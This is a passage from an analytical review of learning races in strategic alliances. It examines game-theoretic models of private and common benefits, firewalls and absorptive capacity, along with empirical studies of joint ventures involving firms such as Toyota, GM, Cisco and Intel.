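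Relative scope also leaves out whether one partner's private benefits hurt the other. If the car maker uses its knowledge of batteries in garden tools, a market the battery maker never meant to enter, $L$ is close to zero. If it instead makes cells for cars that used to run on the battery maker's, $L$ may be very large. Relative scope could be the same in both cases. For alliances between direct rivals, $L$ is probably the more worrying number, and estimating it requires knowing how far the partners' businesses overlap outside the alliance.

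GM and Toyota's venture, NUMMI, lasted 25 years, though we would expect a fierce race from relative scope alone. Both partners had low relative scope, since each owned many other factories and the venture had just one. This suggests that low relative scope is a poor guide to how long an alliance will last, at least when the partners also make something together that sells. The case is consistent with the model, in which a firm with high private benefits may stay if the common benefits are good enough.

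### Partners with unequal stakes

Khanna and colleagues also allow for differences between partners and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, predict that an alliance can run into trouble when the partners' common benefits are unequal. Agarwal and colleagues drew two hypotheses from these ideas and tested them in a laboratory. The first was that alliances do better when common benefits are high relative to private ones, and the second was that they do worse when this ratio differs between the partners.

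To explain why, they draw on the 1994 paper by Gulati, Khanna and Nohria, who argued that alliances are more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates and a bad one otherwise. In the usual story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, or a hare each if they hunt alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing. The race with a prize of 60 has the same structure.

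In Agarwal and colleagues' example with equal partners, each firm earns 170 if both cooperate and 110 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 100 and the other earns 120. Agarwal and colleagues call not cooperating the less risky choice, which is true in the sense that the firm earns either 110 or 120 whatever its partner does. But cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the partner's chance of cooperating is above one in six.

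Their example with unequal partners looks different. The table below gives the battery maker's payoff first and the car maker's second. The payoffs are theirs, but the two firms are illustrative.

| | Car maker cooperates | Car maker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Battery maker cooperates | 270, 80 | 140, 75 |
| Battery maker does not | 160, 65 | 150, 70 |

Both firms still do best when both cooperate. But the battery maker gains 110 by cooperating if its partner also cooperates and loses 10 if its partner doesn't, so it should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-twelve chance that its partner will. The car maker gains or loses only 5, so it should cooperate only if it thinks the battery maker is more likely than not to do so. In this example, the partner with less at stake is the greater danger to the alliance, because a little doubt is enough to stop it from cooperating. The battery maker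 would be wise to pay the car maker something extra for cooperating, and can easily afford to.

Agarwal and colleagues also give reasons that have more to do with people than payoffs. Partners with different stakes have to work out how much each should contribute, which takes more coordination than matching each other's effort. They are also more likely to misunderstand each other and to suspect opportunism where there is none. If the car maker sends only three engineers because the project is small for it, the battery maker may conclude that the car maker is holding back its best people.

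Kapmeier goes further and proposes that common learning can succeed only if both firms expect the same common benefits. This seems too strong. An alliance holds only if each partner finds it worth staying in, but a firm that expects a benefit of 40 and one that expects 400 may both be better off in the alliance than out of it. Equal expectations would make it easier to agree on how much to spend and when to stop, but firms with unequal expectations could often reach agreement by having the one with more to gain pay more of the costs.

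### "Clean models" and "dirty hands"

Two years after publishing the 1998 paper, the *Strategic Management Journal* carried a debate about it. In a short comment, *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, Inkpen (2000) granted that the framework contained some interesting concepts. But he objected that its reliance on simple models from economic theory left it "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management".

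The three replied in the same issue. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (2000), in *The economic modeling of strategy process*, argued that theirs was an economic model of strategy process. Researchers on business strategy often separate content, meaning which strategy a firm chooses, from process, meaning how it arrives at a strategy and carries it out. Khanna and colleagues also took up the question of how to test such a model. They proposed that "clean models" from economics and the "dirty hands" of researchers who study processes up close complement each other. (Both phrases appear in the title of their reply, and they cite a 1987 paper by Hirsch, Michaels and Friedman when they make the proposal.)

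The two sides may have meant somewhat different things by "process". A model of how a firm's spending changes over an alliance describes a process in one sense. An alliance manager would use the word for everyday matters, such as whom to send, what to show visitors, and what to do when a partner's engineers stop answering questions. The model offers little help with these. It is useful to a manager mainly as a reminder of what else a partner could do with the knowledge, which is easy to forget when the joint work is going well.

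NUMMI supports Inkpen's objection to some extent. In a model of this kind, a firm finishes learning at a definite moment and knows it. It is hard to say when GM finished, because some of its managers had learned Toyota's system years before the company did. If GM had wanted to race, it would have struggled to tell whether it was winning. A firm that thinks it has finished because twenty of its managers have learned a skill may leave too early and find that the skill doesn't spread.

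A firm also can't look up the numbers it needs to decide whether to stay. The battery maker might know what its own engineers cost, but it can only guess the car maker's chance of finishing next month, and its guess about $L$ depends on plans that the car maker has good reason to hide. A firm may discover some uses of a skill only after learning it. Khanna and colleagues allowed for part of this in the original paper, which suggests reasons why firms might deviate from the theoretically optimal pattern. Those reasons make the model more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher who finds a firm behaving differently can attribute the difference to one of them.

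Later researchers have used the distinction between private and common benefits for different purposes, including some that don't require a race. *Differential Gains Between Partners in Joint Ventures*, for example, uses private benefits to explain why one partner gains more wealth than the other when they announce a joint venture. It proposes that the partner with less valuable resources will tend to gain more, because it has more to take from the other. This explanation doesn't depend on relative scope or on either partner leaving early.

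The broad claim about the ratio also seems sound. Under fairly modest assumptions, a firm with much to gain outside an alliance and little to gain inside it has more reason to race and to leave, even if its managers don't calculate anything exactly. The claims about timing are less secure, because a firm can leave when it has finished learning, or its partner can spend more at that point, only if somebody notices that the learning is done.

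Researchers could check the claims about timing, but only with unusually detailed records of what each partner could do with the skill outside the alliance, how many people it assigned to learning each month, and when those people became able to work without help. They would have to collect most of this before anyone knew how the alliance ended. Khanna and colleagues are right that an economic model and close observation can complement each other, but a model of this kind depends on that observation. Without it, a researcher who sees a firm leave early can always say that its private benefits must have been high.

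## Why a stronger partner may limit its own learning

In many alliances, one firm can tell from the start that its partner will learn faster. *Learning, knowledge management, and strategic alliances* (Inkpen, 2002) questioned why such a firm would join a learning race. The firm could turn the alliance down, or join and show its partner as little as possible. Either way, the faster learner would gain little from its speed. Inkpen therefore thought the idea of a race to learn "largely unrealistic".

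*Surviving learning races* suggests that some weak firms may survive through their own ability to extend or change what the alliance does, so that it opens up opportunities they couldn't seize alone. In a 2021 model by Arora and colleagues, the stronger partner gains in some conditions by deliberately limiting what it can learn, because the weaker partner will otherwise share nothing.

Their main example comes from a 1994 Harvard Business School case by Clayton Christensen. Nypro, a maker of molded plastics, was working with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on single-use molds for disposable contact lenses. The engineers had to solve many problems together, but Nypro's senior managers opposed attempts to integrate the two teams more fully. Nypro held several patents but protected much of its technology only by secrecy. Vistakon's engineers might learn these secrets and then take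 jobs with Nypro's competitors. Vistakon was also free to develop other ways of making lenses and could use Nypro's methods to do so. Even if the joint project succeeded, Vistakon would know enough about Nypro's manufacturing to bargain harder over prices in later contracts.

The two firms stayed in the alliance but shared less than the project required. A firm that expects to lose a learning race can therefore join an alliance and share too little, which its partner will find harder to detect than a refusal to join.

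### The bargain after sharing

Arora and colleagues model an alliance between a strong partner, F, and a weak partner, A. The firms can first make commitments that affect what they could do alone later. They then decide simultaneously whether to share their knowledge, which costs $I$, split equally. Finally, they bargain. If they complete the project together, they earn $V$. If they part, F gets its outside option $o_F$ and A gets $o_A$. If they never share, both get zero, which can also represent an alliance like Nypro's that continues with little sharing.

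Staying together gains the firms $V - o_F - o_A$ over parting, and they split this gain equally, by the same rule as the manufacturer and the seller in the earlier example. After paying its half of the sharing cost, A ends up with

$$o_A + \frac{V - o_F - o_A}{2} - \frac{I}{2} = \frac{(V - I) - (o_F - o_A)}{2}$$

F's payoff is the same except that the gap between the outside options is added instead of subtracted:

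$$\frac{(V - I) + (o_F - o_A)}{2}$$

The two payoffs add up to $V - I$, so sharing is efficient whenever $V$ is at least $I$. But A gains from it only if $V - I$ is at least as large as $o_F - o_A$. Neither firm will share alone, because it would pay $I/2$ and only its partner would benefit. Some alliances that would create value therefore never get any sharing. (When both would gain, they are still in an assurance game, a problem that Arora and colleagues leave aside.)

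Suppose that $V$ is 100, $I$ is 60 and A's outside option is 10. F learns fast, so its outside option is 70. Sharing would create 40, which is less than the gap of 60 between the outside options. When the firms bargained, staying together would be worth only 20 more than parting. A would get its outside option of 10 plus half of that 20, but it would already have spent 30 on sharing, so it would end at −10. F would end at 50. Because A would lose by sharing, it refuses, and both firms get 0.

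A would not leave the alliance halfway through, because once it has spent its 30, the 20 it gets by staying is still better than the 10 it could get outside. It makes its mistake when it starts to share, so any protection has to be in place before then.

F can provide this protection with a firewall, a rule or structure that keeps A's information from F staff who could use it to compete. The table shows what happens as stricter firewalls reduce F's outside option.

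| F's outside option | F's payoff if both share | A's payoff if both share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no firewall) | 50 | −10 | A refuses, both get 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | A is just willing to share |
| 45 | 37.5 | 2.5 | both share |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | both share |

F earns 37.5 with a wall that cuts its outside option to 45. F was never going to get 50, so earning less than that is not a sacrifice.

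To achieve this, the wall has to block only uses that require F to break with A, such as a competing product. F can keep any private benefit that it would have whether it stays or leaves, because that benefit adds the same amount to $V$ and $o_F$ and so doesn't change A's payoff.

### No sharing, restraint or a race

Arora and colleagues next let each firm choose a high or a low absorptive capacity before sharing anything. Both levels cost the same, so a firm would choose the low one only for a strategic reason. Suppose $I$ stays at 60, F's outside option is 70 with high capacity and 45 with low, and A's is 10 with high capacity. The outcome then depends on $V$.

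If $V$ is below 95, the firms don't share. At 90, A would end at −2.5 even with F's firewall in place. If $V$ is at least 95 but below 120, F limits its own learning with the firewall and both firms share. If $V$ is 120 or more, both firms choose high capacity and still share. At 130, F earns 65 without the firewall and would earn 52.5 with it, while A earns 5, so it still agrees to share. Whenever the firms share, the weak partner chooses high capacity because that improves its own terms and narrows the gap.

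This partly answers Inkpen. A firm may join a race it expects to lose if the joint project is valuable enough to leave it better off anyway. However, this race is milder than the one in Khanna and colleagues' model, where the firm that finishes learning first may leave. Here both firms learn as much as they can, bargain over the result and finish the project together.

F could also narrow the gap by teaching A. If A's outside option rose from 10 to 30, the gap would fall to 40, and F would earn 40 and A nothing, just as if F had cut its own outside option to 50. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may be why Toyota opened its operations to General Motors. But after the teaching, the firms' outside options would add up to the full 100, so they would lose nothing by parting, whereas with the wall they would lose 40. A strong partner that wants a long alliance would therefore do better to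 build the wall, unless teaching also makes the joint project more valuable, as it surely did at Toyota's factory with GM.

### Firewalls at Cisco, Toyota and Intel

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has run many alliances. Steve Steinhilber, then its vice president for strategic alliances, wrote that one of the most contentious issues in an alliance agreement is how to treat the general know-how that each firm's employees pick up from the other's confidential information. He recommended that a firm sometimes restrict a partner's information to certain employees and set up firewalls to keep it from groups developing similar technology independently.

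Arora and colleagues interpret such walls as a way for Cisco to reduce its own absorptive capacity. They accept that Cisco would probably take a wall down if the alliance failed, but its other groups would then get the information late, which lowers Cisco's outside option and raises its partner's. This is plausible, though Steinhilber also gives a simpler reason. He worried about "tainting" the independent groups, and a firm that can show its engineers never saw a partner's secrets can better defend itself if the partner accuses it of stealing them. Cisco might want the wall for that reason even if the wall did nothing to encourage sharing.

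Toyota separates the consultants who help its suppliers from the staff who buy from them. A supplier that lets an expert study its factory reveals its true costs, and a buyer who knew those costs could demand a lower price. Dyer and Nobeoka (1998), in *Creating and Managing a High Performance Knowledge-Sharing Network*, interviewed 30 Toyota executives and managers at 21 suppliers. Toyota had about fifty consultants in Japan. It didn't charge for their help or ask for an immediate price cut or a share of the savings, though suppliers said they often shared some of the savings because they felt obliged to. In a 1992 survey of 38 suppliers, the average supplier reported 4.2 visits a year from Toyota staff, each lasting about three days.

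The consultants and the buyers were not completely separate. Suppliers usually requested the consultants through the purchasing division. An executive at one American supplier told Dyer and Nobeoka that his company had made many of the improvements the consultants suggested, but still couldn't reach Toyota's target cost and asked for a higher price. The purchasing manager took out a list of everything the consultants had recommended and went through it item by item. The supplier had done about two thirds, and the manager politely told the executive that his company wouldn't need the increase once it had done the rest.

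The reported gains explain why suppliers still kept asking for help. In the 31 projects that Toyota's American consultants had completed by November 1996, output per worker rose by an average of 124 percent and inventories fell by 75 percent. Toyota had picked these suppliers partly for their enthusiasm and their chances of success, so others might have gained less. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Supplier Networks To Learn Faster* also reports that suppliers' operations for Toyota had 14 percent higher output per worker and half as many defects as their operations for its rivals. If the gains were close to this size, many suppliers would have let the consultants in without a firewall, as in the model's case where $V$ is high.

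Toyota also made secrecy less important. It treated production know-how as belonging to the whole network, and suppliers in the United States that accepted its free consulting had to let other companies see the results. Suppliers could still close off parts of the plant where Toyota hadn't helped, and Toyota kept direct competitors out of the same study groups. These two limits protect a supplier from its rivals, and the separation of consultants from buyers protects it from Toyota.

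Intel fits the model more closely. It wants other firms to make products such as graphics cards, because they increase demand for its processors. Intel calls this "Job 1". "Job 2" is to build profitable businesses of its own in the same markets, so a firm that helps with Job 1 may later have to compete with Intel. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel believed it lacked the capabilities to enter every such market, and so needed other firms to enter. Those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits afterwards. The paper emphasizes that Intel addressed this fear by using its organizational structure and processes as commitments.

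The Intel Architecture Lab was one of these structures. Intel judged the lab by how well it promoted the whole industry and gave it no products to sell and no profit target. Craig Kinnie, who ran it, said that the separation between the lab and Intel's product groups had to be "observable from the outside", because other firms would trust the lab less if it were inside those groups.

Independent firms sometimes innovate more when a powerful firm enters their market. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* found that other developers' innovation increased substantially when Google entered the market for photography apps on its Android system in 2015. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that Android developers changed how they created and captured value when they faced the threat of Google's entry, and that the threat may have pushed some of them into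 less lucrative areas. However, an app developer can respond to competition without teaching Google anything, so these findings provide little evidence about a firm like Nypro, which had to reveal its methods to take part.

### Whether the weaker partner can trust the wall

A firewall encourages sharing only if A can see it and F can't easily remove it. In the example, F earns 37.5 with the firewall. If F could secretly remove it after A had shared, F would earn 50 and A would be worse off. A knows this, so F's promise to keep the firewall should not be enough to persuade A to share.

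If F's wall cuts its outside option to 45, A gains 2.5 from sharing when the wall holds and loses 10 when it doesn't, so A should share only if it thinks the wall has at least an 80 percent chance of holding. If F builds a thicker wall that cuts its outside option to 30, A gains 10 when it holds and needs only 50 percent confidence. A strong partner that can't prove its good faith may therefore have to give up more than one that can.

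Intel's lab was visible because outsiders dealt with it directly. A rule about which engineers may open a file is much harder for a partner to check, and so is an AI developer's promise to keep a partner's findings from its training teams. A firm with many alliances may be easier to trust, since it could lose the others if word spread that it had broken such a promise in one. This helps to explain why Cisco would take such care, but the model leaves out reputation and assumes that a commitment is visible and irreversible.

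A wall may also damage the joint work. Arora and colleagues say that letting absorptive capacity also raise $V$ would be easy but would add no insight. I think this effect matters quite a lot in practice. With F's outside option at 45, A has only 2.5 to spare, so it stops sharing if the wall reduces $V$ by more than 5. Preventing engineers from discussing a problem with the colleagues who know most about it could easily reduce $V$ by that much. The best wall would block the uses A fears while leaving the joint team free to ask for help, but it may be impossible to build one that does both.

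### Why F can't simply pay

F would gain so much from A's knowledge that it could afford to pay A to share it. In the model, paying doesn't work because no court can tell whether A shared what it knows. A could take the money, send its engineers to the meetings and have them say nothing useful.

A termination fee, which F would pay if the alliance ended early, has a similar flaw. Suppose the fee is 15 and F has no firewall. The fee improves A's bargaining position, so A would now end up with 5 if it shared. But if A refuses to share and the alliance collapses, A collects the 15 without spending anything. Raising the fee doesn't help, because A always gets 10 more by refusing than by sharing.

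Fixing the division of the gains in advance works better. The firms could set up an equity alliance, in which ownership shares determine who gets what, and give A more than half of the gain from staying together. In the example without a firewall, this gain is 20. If A gets all of it, A breaks even and F earns 40, which is as much as F could earn with the best possible wall. But if F's outside option were 75 instead of 70, the gain would be only 15, and A would end at −5 even if it got all of it. The arrangement also fails if the firms can renegotiate after sharing, because F will use its stronger position to change the terms.

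Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might do better. Their assumption that sharing can't be enforced at all also seems somewhat too strong. A contract can require a firm to admit visitors to its factory or assign a certain number of engineers, and Toyota's list shows that a buyer can check whether a supplier has made specific changes. The assumption is most reasonable for know-how, which a firm can withhold while appearing to cooperate.

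### How uncertainty can help

The analysis so far has assumed that the joint project is always worth more than separation. Arora and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the firms learn $V$ only after they have shared. They may then find that $V$ is so low that they do better apart.

Uncertainty about $V$ can make A more willing to share. In the example without a firewall, $V$ was a certain 100 and A ended at −10. Suppose $V$ is instead equally likely to be 20 or 180. If it is 20, the firms part and A keeps its outside option of 10, which leaves it at −20 after its costs. If it is 180, staying together gains them 100, and A ends at 30. On average A gains 5, so it shares even without a firewall. This happens because the outside options limit the firms' losses if the project fails without limiting their gains if it succeeds.

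This result holds only if A cares only about the average. Weaker partners are often small companies, and one that could not survive the loss of 20 would refuse. If F is likely to leave and use A's methods against it, A would also need a wall that lasts longer than the alliance, since one that comes down the day the alliance ends gives A little protection.

A strong partner may gain from knowing less about its partner's outside option, as well as less about its technology. Say that $V$ is 100, sharing costs each firm 31 and F's outside option is 60. If both firms knew that A's outside option was 20, A would lose 1 by sharing, so it would refuse. Suppose instead that A's outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only A will learn its value. Half the time A makes the final offer and keeps 40. The rest of the time F makes it, and its best choice is to offer A 20, which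 A rejects if it can get more elsewhere. The firms therefore part one time in four, even though they would do better together. But A now gains 1.5 on average after its costs, so it shares, and F earns an average of 34 instead of nothing.

### Several partners at once

A strong firm often has more than one ally, and managers have commonly seen similar allies as a problem because they compete with each other. Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of similarity between allies, one that increases sharing and one that reduces it.

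Suppose F develops AI algorithms with A, then drops A and starts a rival project using what A taught it. If B has skills similar to A's, B can help F finish that project. Arora and colleagues call this substitutability in implementation. It makes A easier to replace, so A is less willing to share its knowledge.

Now suppose F drops both partners. It can start two equally good rival projects if A and B taught it different things, but the second is worth less if they taught it much the same thing. In that case, F might put one group of engineers on image classification and the other on speech recognition, which it values less. This substitutability in rival benefits weakens F's threat to leave both partners, so both are more willing to share.

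Let $m$ be the value that a remaining partner adds to F's rival project, and $d$ the value that F loses because its partners' lessons overlap. If A and B have outside options of zero and their projects don't otherwise support each other, they share when

$$V - I \ge o_F + \frac{m - d}{3}$$

The division by three comes from the Shapley value, a rule that pays each firm its average contribution over every order in which the three could have joined. With $V$ at 100, $I$ at 60 and $o_F$ at 45, a single partner would refuse to share, because $V - I$ is only 40. If F has two partners, with $d$ at 30 and $m$ at zero, the right-hand side falls to 35 and both partners share, but with $m$ at 30 and $d$ at zero, it rises to 55 and neither partner shares. If the two projects also make each other more valuable, sharing becomes easier still.

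F wants just enough overlap to get its partners to share. In the example with $m$ at zero, a $d$ of 15 is enough, and F earns 80 from the two alliances. With a $d$ of 30 it earns 75, because the extra overlap weakens its bargaining position. Arora and colleagues conclude that a firm should often choose partners that are neither too similar nor too different.

They suggest this may explain why studies of alliance portfolios disagree. Some have found that moderate similarity is best, others that more diversity steadily helps or steadily hurts, and one found no significant relationship with innovation. The model allows for most of these results, depending on which kind of similarity matters more and how willing the partners were to share at the start. The model is therefore hard to refute until someone measures the two kinds of similarity separately.

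## How often alliance partners race

If alliance partners often race, one firm's skills should come to resemble its partner's, that firm should gain more than its partner, and the alliance should end soon after the firm has learned what it wanted. Researchers have looked for each of these signs in large samples, but rarely for all three in the same alliances. One sign alone doesn't establish that there was a race, because each has other possible causes. For example, two firms' skills may converge because both learned, and an alliance may end because its product didn't sell.

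### Whether partners' technologies converge

Mowery and colleagues measured learning with patents. An American patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a firm that learns from its partner should cite the partner's patents more often once the alliance begins. A firm's cross-citation rate is the percentage of citations in its patents that go to its partner's patents. Mowery and colleagues added the two firms' rates together for each pair of partners, and compared the total for patents from 1979 to 1984 with the total for patents from 1987 to 1994.

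Mowery and colleagues did this for 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American partner, and for 858 random pairs of firms that had not allied. After allowing for nationality and industry, the allies' combined rate rose by 0.06 percentage points more than the other pairs' rate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.62 points greater for the allies. This difference was statistically significant, and large compared with the allies' combined rate before the alliance, which averaged 0.57 percent. They concluded that some partners had converged while others had diverged, and that these changes had cancelled out in the average.

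The combined rate rose in 191 of the 792 alliances, or 24 percent, by an average of 2.1 points. The reported averages imply that it fell by an average of about 0.4 points across the other 601, though some of those may not have changed. So most partners did not converge, though the rest converged a good deal.

The comparison with random pairs probably exaggerates the alliances' effect. Random pairs often never cite each other's patents, and such pairs can't diverge. Firms also tend to ally with firms whose patents they already cite, as Mowery and colleagues found. The allies therefore had more room to change in either direction, and some of the 0.62 points might have appeared even if they had never worked together.

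We also can't tell from a combined rate whether one partner learned more than the other. Mowery and colleagues looked separately at the 382 firms in the alliances that converged. Firms learned more if they already cited their partner's patents, which supports the idea of absorptive capacity. But among the 155 firms with enough data, those that spent more on research relative to sales did not learn more, and larger firms learned less. Japanese firms, which had a reputation for racing, learned no more than others.

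Among the alliances that converged, partners in the same line of business converged less than other partners did. They may have guarded their knowledge more carefully, or had less left to learn. Only about 15 of the 191 alliances were between such partners, so the finding is fragile and the sample provides little evidence about direct rivals.

Patents also contain only knowledge that someone has written down. Mowery and colleagues assume that tacit knowledge moves with it. That assumption is reasonable for chip design but less so for what Toyota taught at NUMMI.

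### Joint ventures as Trojan horses

In the 1980s some American writers accused Japanese firms of using joint ventures to quietly learn their partners' skills before buying the partners out or leaving. Reich and Mankin made this case in "Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1986.

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, followed Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States over time and concluded that the Japanese partners did not behave in this way. Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002), in *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter a Culturally Distant Market?*, give counts from a 1995 version of the study, which covered 58 ventures that were manufacturing in the United States in 1980.

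| What had happened by 1989 | Ventures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese partner bought full ownership | 13 | 22% |
| American partner bought the Japanese partner out | 7 | 12% |
| Ownership unchanged | 21 | 36% |
| Liquidated | 4 | 7% |
| Not in any of these counts | 13 | 22% |

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow expected that a Japanese firm that had learned enough would buy out its partner. It could instead close the venture and start its own, but that would take time. Or it could stay and overcharge the venture for supplies, but the American partner could then withhold its contribution or report the overcharging to the tax authorities.

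The 13 Japanese buyouts fit the accusation, while 28 ventures contradict it because the American partner bought them or their ownership didn't change. Counting all four liquidations as Japanese exits raises the first total only to 17. Japanese firms bought out their partners more often than American firms did, by 13 to 7, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in four. A buyout also needn't result from learning. Japanese firms were investing heavily in the United States in the 1980s and may simply have wanted more factories.

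These totals are less reliable because they leave out 13 ventures. If all 13 had ended with a Japanese firm taking what it wanted, 30 ventures would fit the accusation and 28 would contradict it. That is unlikely, but in a sample this small, the missing cases could change which group is larger.

Partners can also race in a venture whose ownership never changes. Mowery and colleagues repeat a complaint that an American executive made to Hamel about a Japanese partner: "We established them in their core business". The partner had mastered the American firm's process technology and was challenging the firm outside Japan. Yet the alliance was 20 years old, so a researcher who counted buyouts and closures could easily have recorded it as stable. Hennart, Roehl and Hagen accept that the counts can't rule out that a Japanese firm stayed in the venture and used what it learned there in its own factories.

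The sample also contains too many long-lived ventures, because it covers those running in a single year. Suppose firms form 20 ventures every year, of which 10 last two years and 10 last ten years. At any time, 20 short ventures and 100 long ones are running. Short ventures are therefore half of those formed but only one in six of those sampled. If racing partners leave early, many had already left by 1980, so the sample misses them.

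Hennart, Roehl and Hagen reasoned that if Japanese firms gained a lot by exploiting American partners, those that entered the United States through a joint venture should have grown faster there than those that entered alone. They took 65 Japanese manufacturers that had entered by 1985 and compared the size of their American operations in 1989. After allowing for each firm's years in the country, cash flow, exports and industry, they found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of employees, products or subsidiaries.

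Assuming they used natural logarithms, their estimate implies that firms that entered through a joint venture had 23 percent fewer employees than the other firms. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 percent fewer to 42 percent more, so a very large advantage from having a partner is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. Firms that took a partner may also have known less about the United States to begin with, in which case just keeping up with the others would have been a gain.

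### Specializing instead of learning

In 2002, Ming Zeng and Jean-François Hennart offered a different account, arguing that most alliance partners specialize and rely on access to each other's skills, which researchers call cooperative specialization. These partners continue to need each other, so their alliances should last.

Ishii and Hennart (2010), in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe*, compared this account with the Trojan horse account. They listed all the Japanese–European joint ventures that were manufacturing in 1987, followed them to 1996, and counted how many had developed as each account predicts. Japanese firms' behavior fitted cooperative specialization better. In *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe* (2009), they had reached the same conclusion about two-partner ventures in Europe.

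Ishii and Hennart point out that ventures can break up for reasons unrelated to stealing knowledge, so counting breakups tends to overstate how many Japanese firms raced. Even with this overcount, specialization fit the data better than racing. But their sample came from a single year, so it probably missed many ventures that had broken up quickly, which biases the result toward specialization. It is hard to know which error is larger.

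Divergence is better evidence for specialization than long life is, because a firm that absorbs its partner's skills should become more like it. In *An empirical investigation of joint venture dynamics*, Nakamura, Shaver and Yeung (1996) had already compared partners in American-Japanese joint ventures by research spending and foreign sales relative to total sales, and found that some converged and others diverged. Mowery and colleagues objected that company-wide figures can hardly reflect an alliance that may cover a single product. Their own patent data, which also cover whole companies, have a milder form of the same problem but led to a similar result. Mowery and colleagues also found signs of divergence in licences and other one-way contracts, which makes sense because a firm that can license a technology has less reason to develop its own.

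However, specialization can still leave a firm vulnerable to its partner. A firm that gives up manufacturing because its partner does it well will earn less if it has to leave the alliance, so the partner can demand better terms without having learned anything from it.

### Partners with similar or different skills

In *Learning from competing partners*, Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000) studied alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. They distinguished scale alliances, in which the partners contribute similar capabilities, from link alliances, in which they contribute different ones. Two car makers have a scale alliance if they build an engine together so that each can buy it more cheaply. They have a link alliance if one designs a car and the other sells it, and each then has a skill that the other may want to learn.

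They found that link alliances were more likely to be reorganized or taken over by one partner, while scale alliances more often continued without major changes. Both kinds were equally likely to shut down, and at similar ages. If partners usually raced and then walked away, we would expect link alliances to shut down more often. The pattern fits better with learning that shifts bargaining power, so that the partners change their terms or one buys the other's share.

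Dussauge and colleagues treat these outcomes as indicators of learning, and conclude that partners learn more in link alliances. This is plausible, but we can't also use their results to show that learning causes takeovers, because they didn't measure learning separately. One partner might take over a link alliance because it has more cash, or because it is tired of consulting the other about every decision.

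*Asymmetric performance* (2004), a later study by the same three researchers, examined 135 alliances between competing car makers from 1966 to 1995. It looked at an outcome outside the alliance, the partners' relative market shares, and found that link alliances led to larger changes. A gain in market share is closer to what a firm would hope to get from a race. But the researchers attribute the shift partly to learning by doing, which can be unequal even if neither firm studies the other. For example, if one partner builds a joint car and the other only sells it, the builder gets better at building cars.

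Competitors also seem to know that link alliances are riskier than scale alliances. Garrette, Dussauge and Mitchell, in *Alliances With Competitors*, found that firms tend to choose stronger protection for them. The link alliances we observe therefore usually have those protections, and without them the partners' gains might have been much more unequal.

### What investors expect from the faster learner

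*Asymmetric Learning Capabilities and Stock Market Returns* (Yang, Zheng and Zaheer, 2015) is a direct test of whether the better learner gains more. It covers 610 research and development alliances in the American computing and biopharmaceutical industries from 1984 to 2003. It uses an event study, which compares the change in a firm's share price around an announcement with the change that would normally be expected given the rest of the market. The difference is the firm's abnormal return.

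Firms that were better than their partners at learning the other firm's know-how had higher abnormal returns. The difference in returns was larger when the two firms served similar markets and smaller when they shared ownership of the alliance. Both results fit a learning race, because a rival can do more damage with what it learns, and shared ownership gives each firm a stake in the other's success.

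The second result can be consistent with Mowery and colleagues' finding that partners converged more in joint ventures than in contract-only alliances, because partners that share ownership may learn more in total while gaining less at each other's expense. Similarly, rivals may let less knowledge pass between them, as the small group of same-industry partners in that study did, and still have more to fear from what does.

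Share prices at an announcement reflect what investors expect, and investors can't see what the partners will do later. A good learner may also be a well-run firm that would gain more from any alliance. And if one partner brought less valuable resources, it can gain more than the other without a race, as Kumar proposes in a study of differential gains in joint ventures. Unequal gains are therefore fairly weak evidence of racing unless we also know that the better learner gained more, which is why Yang and colleagues' measure of learning ability is useful.

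### When slower learners catch up

*Stand to lose* (2019), a conference paper on American high-technology alliances from 1990 to 2006, reports that firms allied with superior learners got better at learning from them over time. This gives a firm some reason to join a race it expects to lose, since it may do better in the next one.

Friedmann (2022), in *Revisiting the Dynamics of Knowledge Spillover in Interfirm Alliances*, studied how firms from emerging economies change roles from one alliance to the next. He calls a firm that mostly receives knowledge a student and one that mostly provides it a teacher. To learn from a well-guarded teacher, a student has to get around the teacher's defenses, and in doing so it learns how they work. Friedmann found that such students later used similar defenses to protect their own knowledge in other alliances.

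Friedmann also found that a firm can gain when its knowledge leaks to a partner, because the partner may combine that knowledge with its own skills to invent something the firm can then learn from. He calls this "spillback". For example, a battery maker whose partner uses its cell designs in a new cooling system might learn to design cells that need less cooling. The benefit appeared only when the leaks were not excessive and the partner didn't use the knowledge to duplicate the firm's own work. Under these conditions, a firm loses less by being open than a simple model of a race suggests.

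A firm's home country also seems to matter. Friedmann found that differences between national innovation systems, including how governments support research, help explain why some firms learn more from foreign partners. These differences may account for some of what earlier writers attributed to a national determination to learn.

### What the end of an alliance can mean

An alliance between two drug makers may end after three years because the project finished on time, because the drug failed its trials, or because one firm learned to do the work alone. All three look the same in a database that has only the start and end dates. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how long the partners had planned to work together, how the project went, and what each firm did next. A firm that leaves the alliance early and soon sells a similar product of its own is much more likely to have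 raced than one that stops working in the field.

A change in the contract is also an unclear sign of a learning race. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, a working paper from the IESE business school, found that partners were more likely to alter their contract during strategic change. They may do so because one of them has learned a great deal or because one has a new plan for its business.

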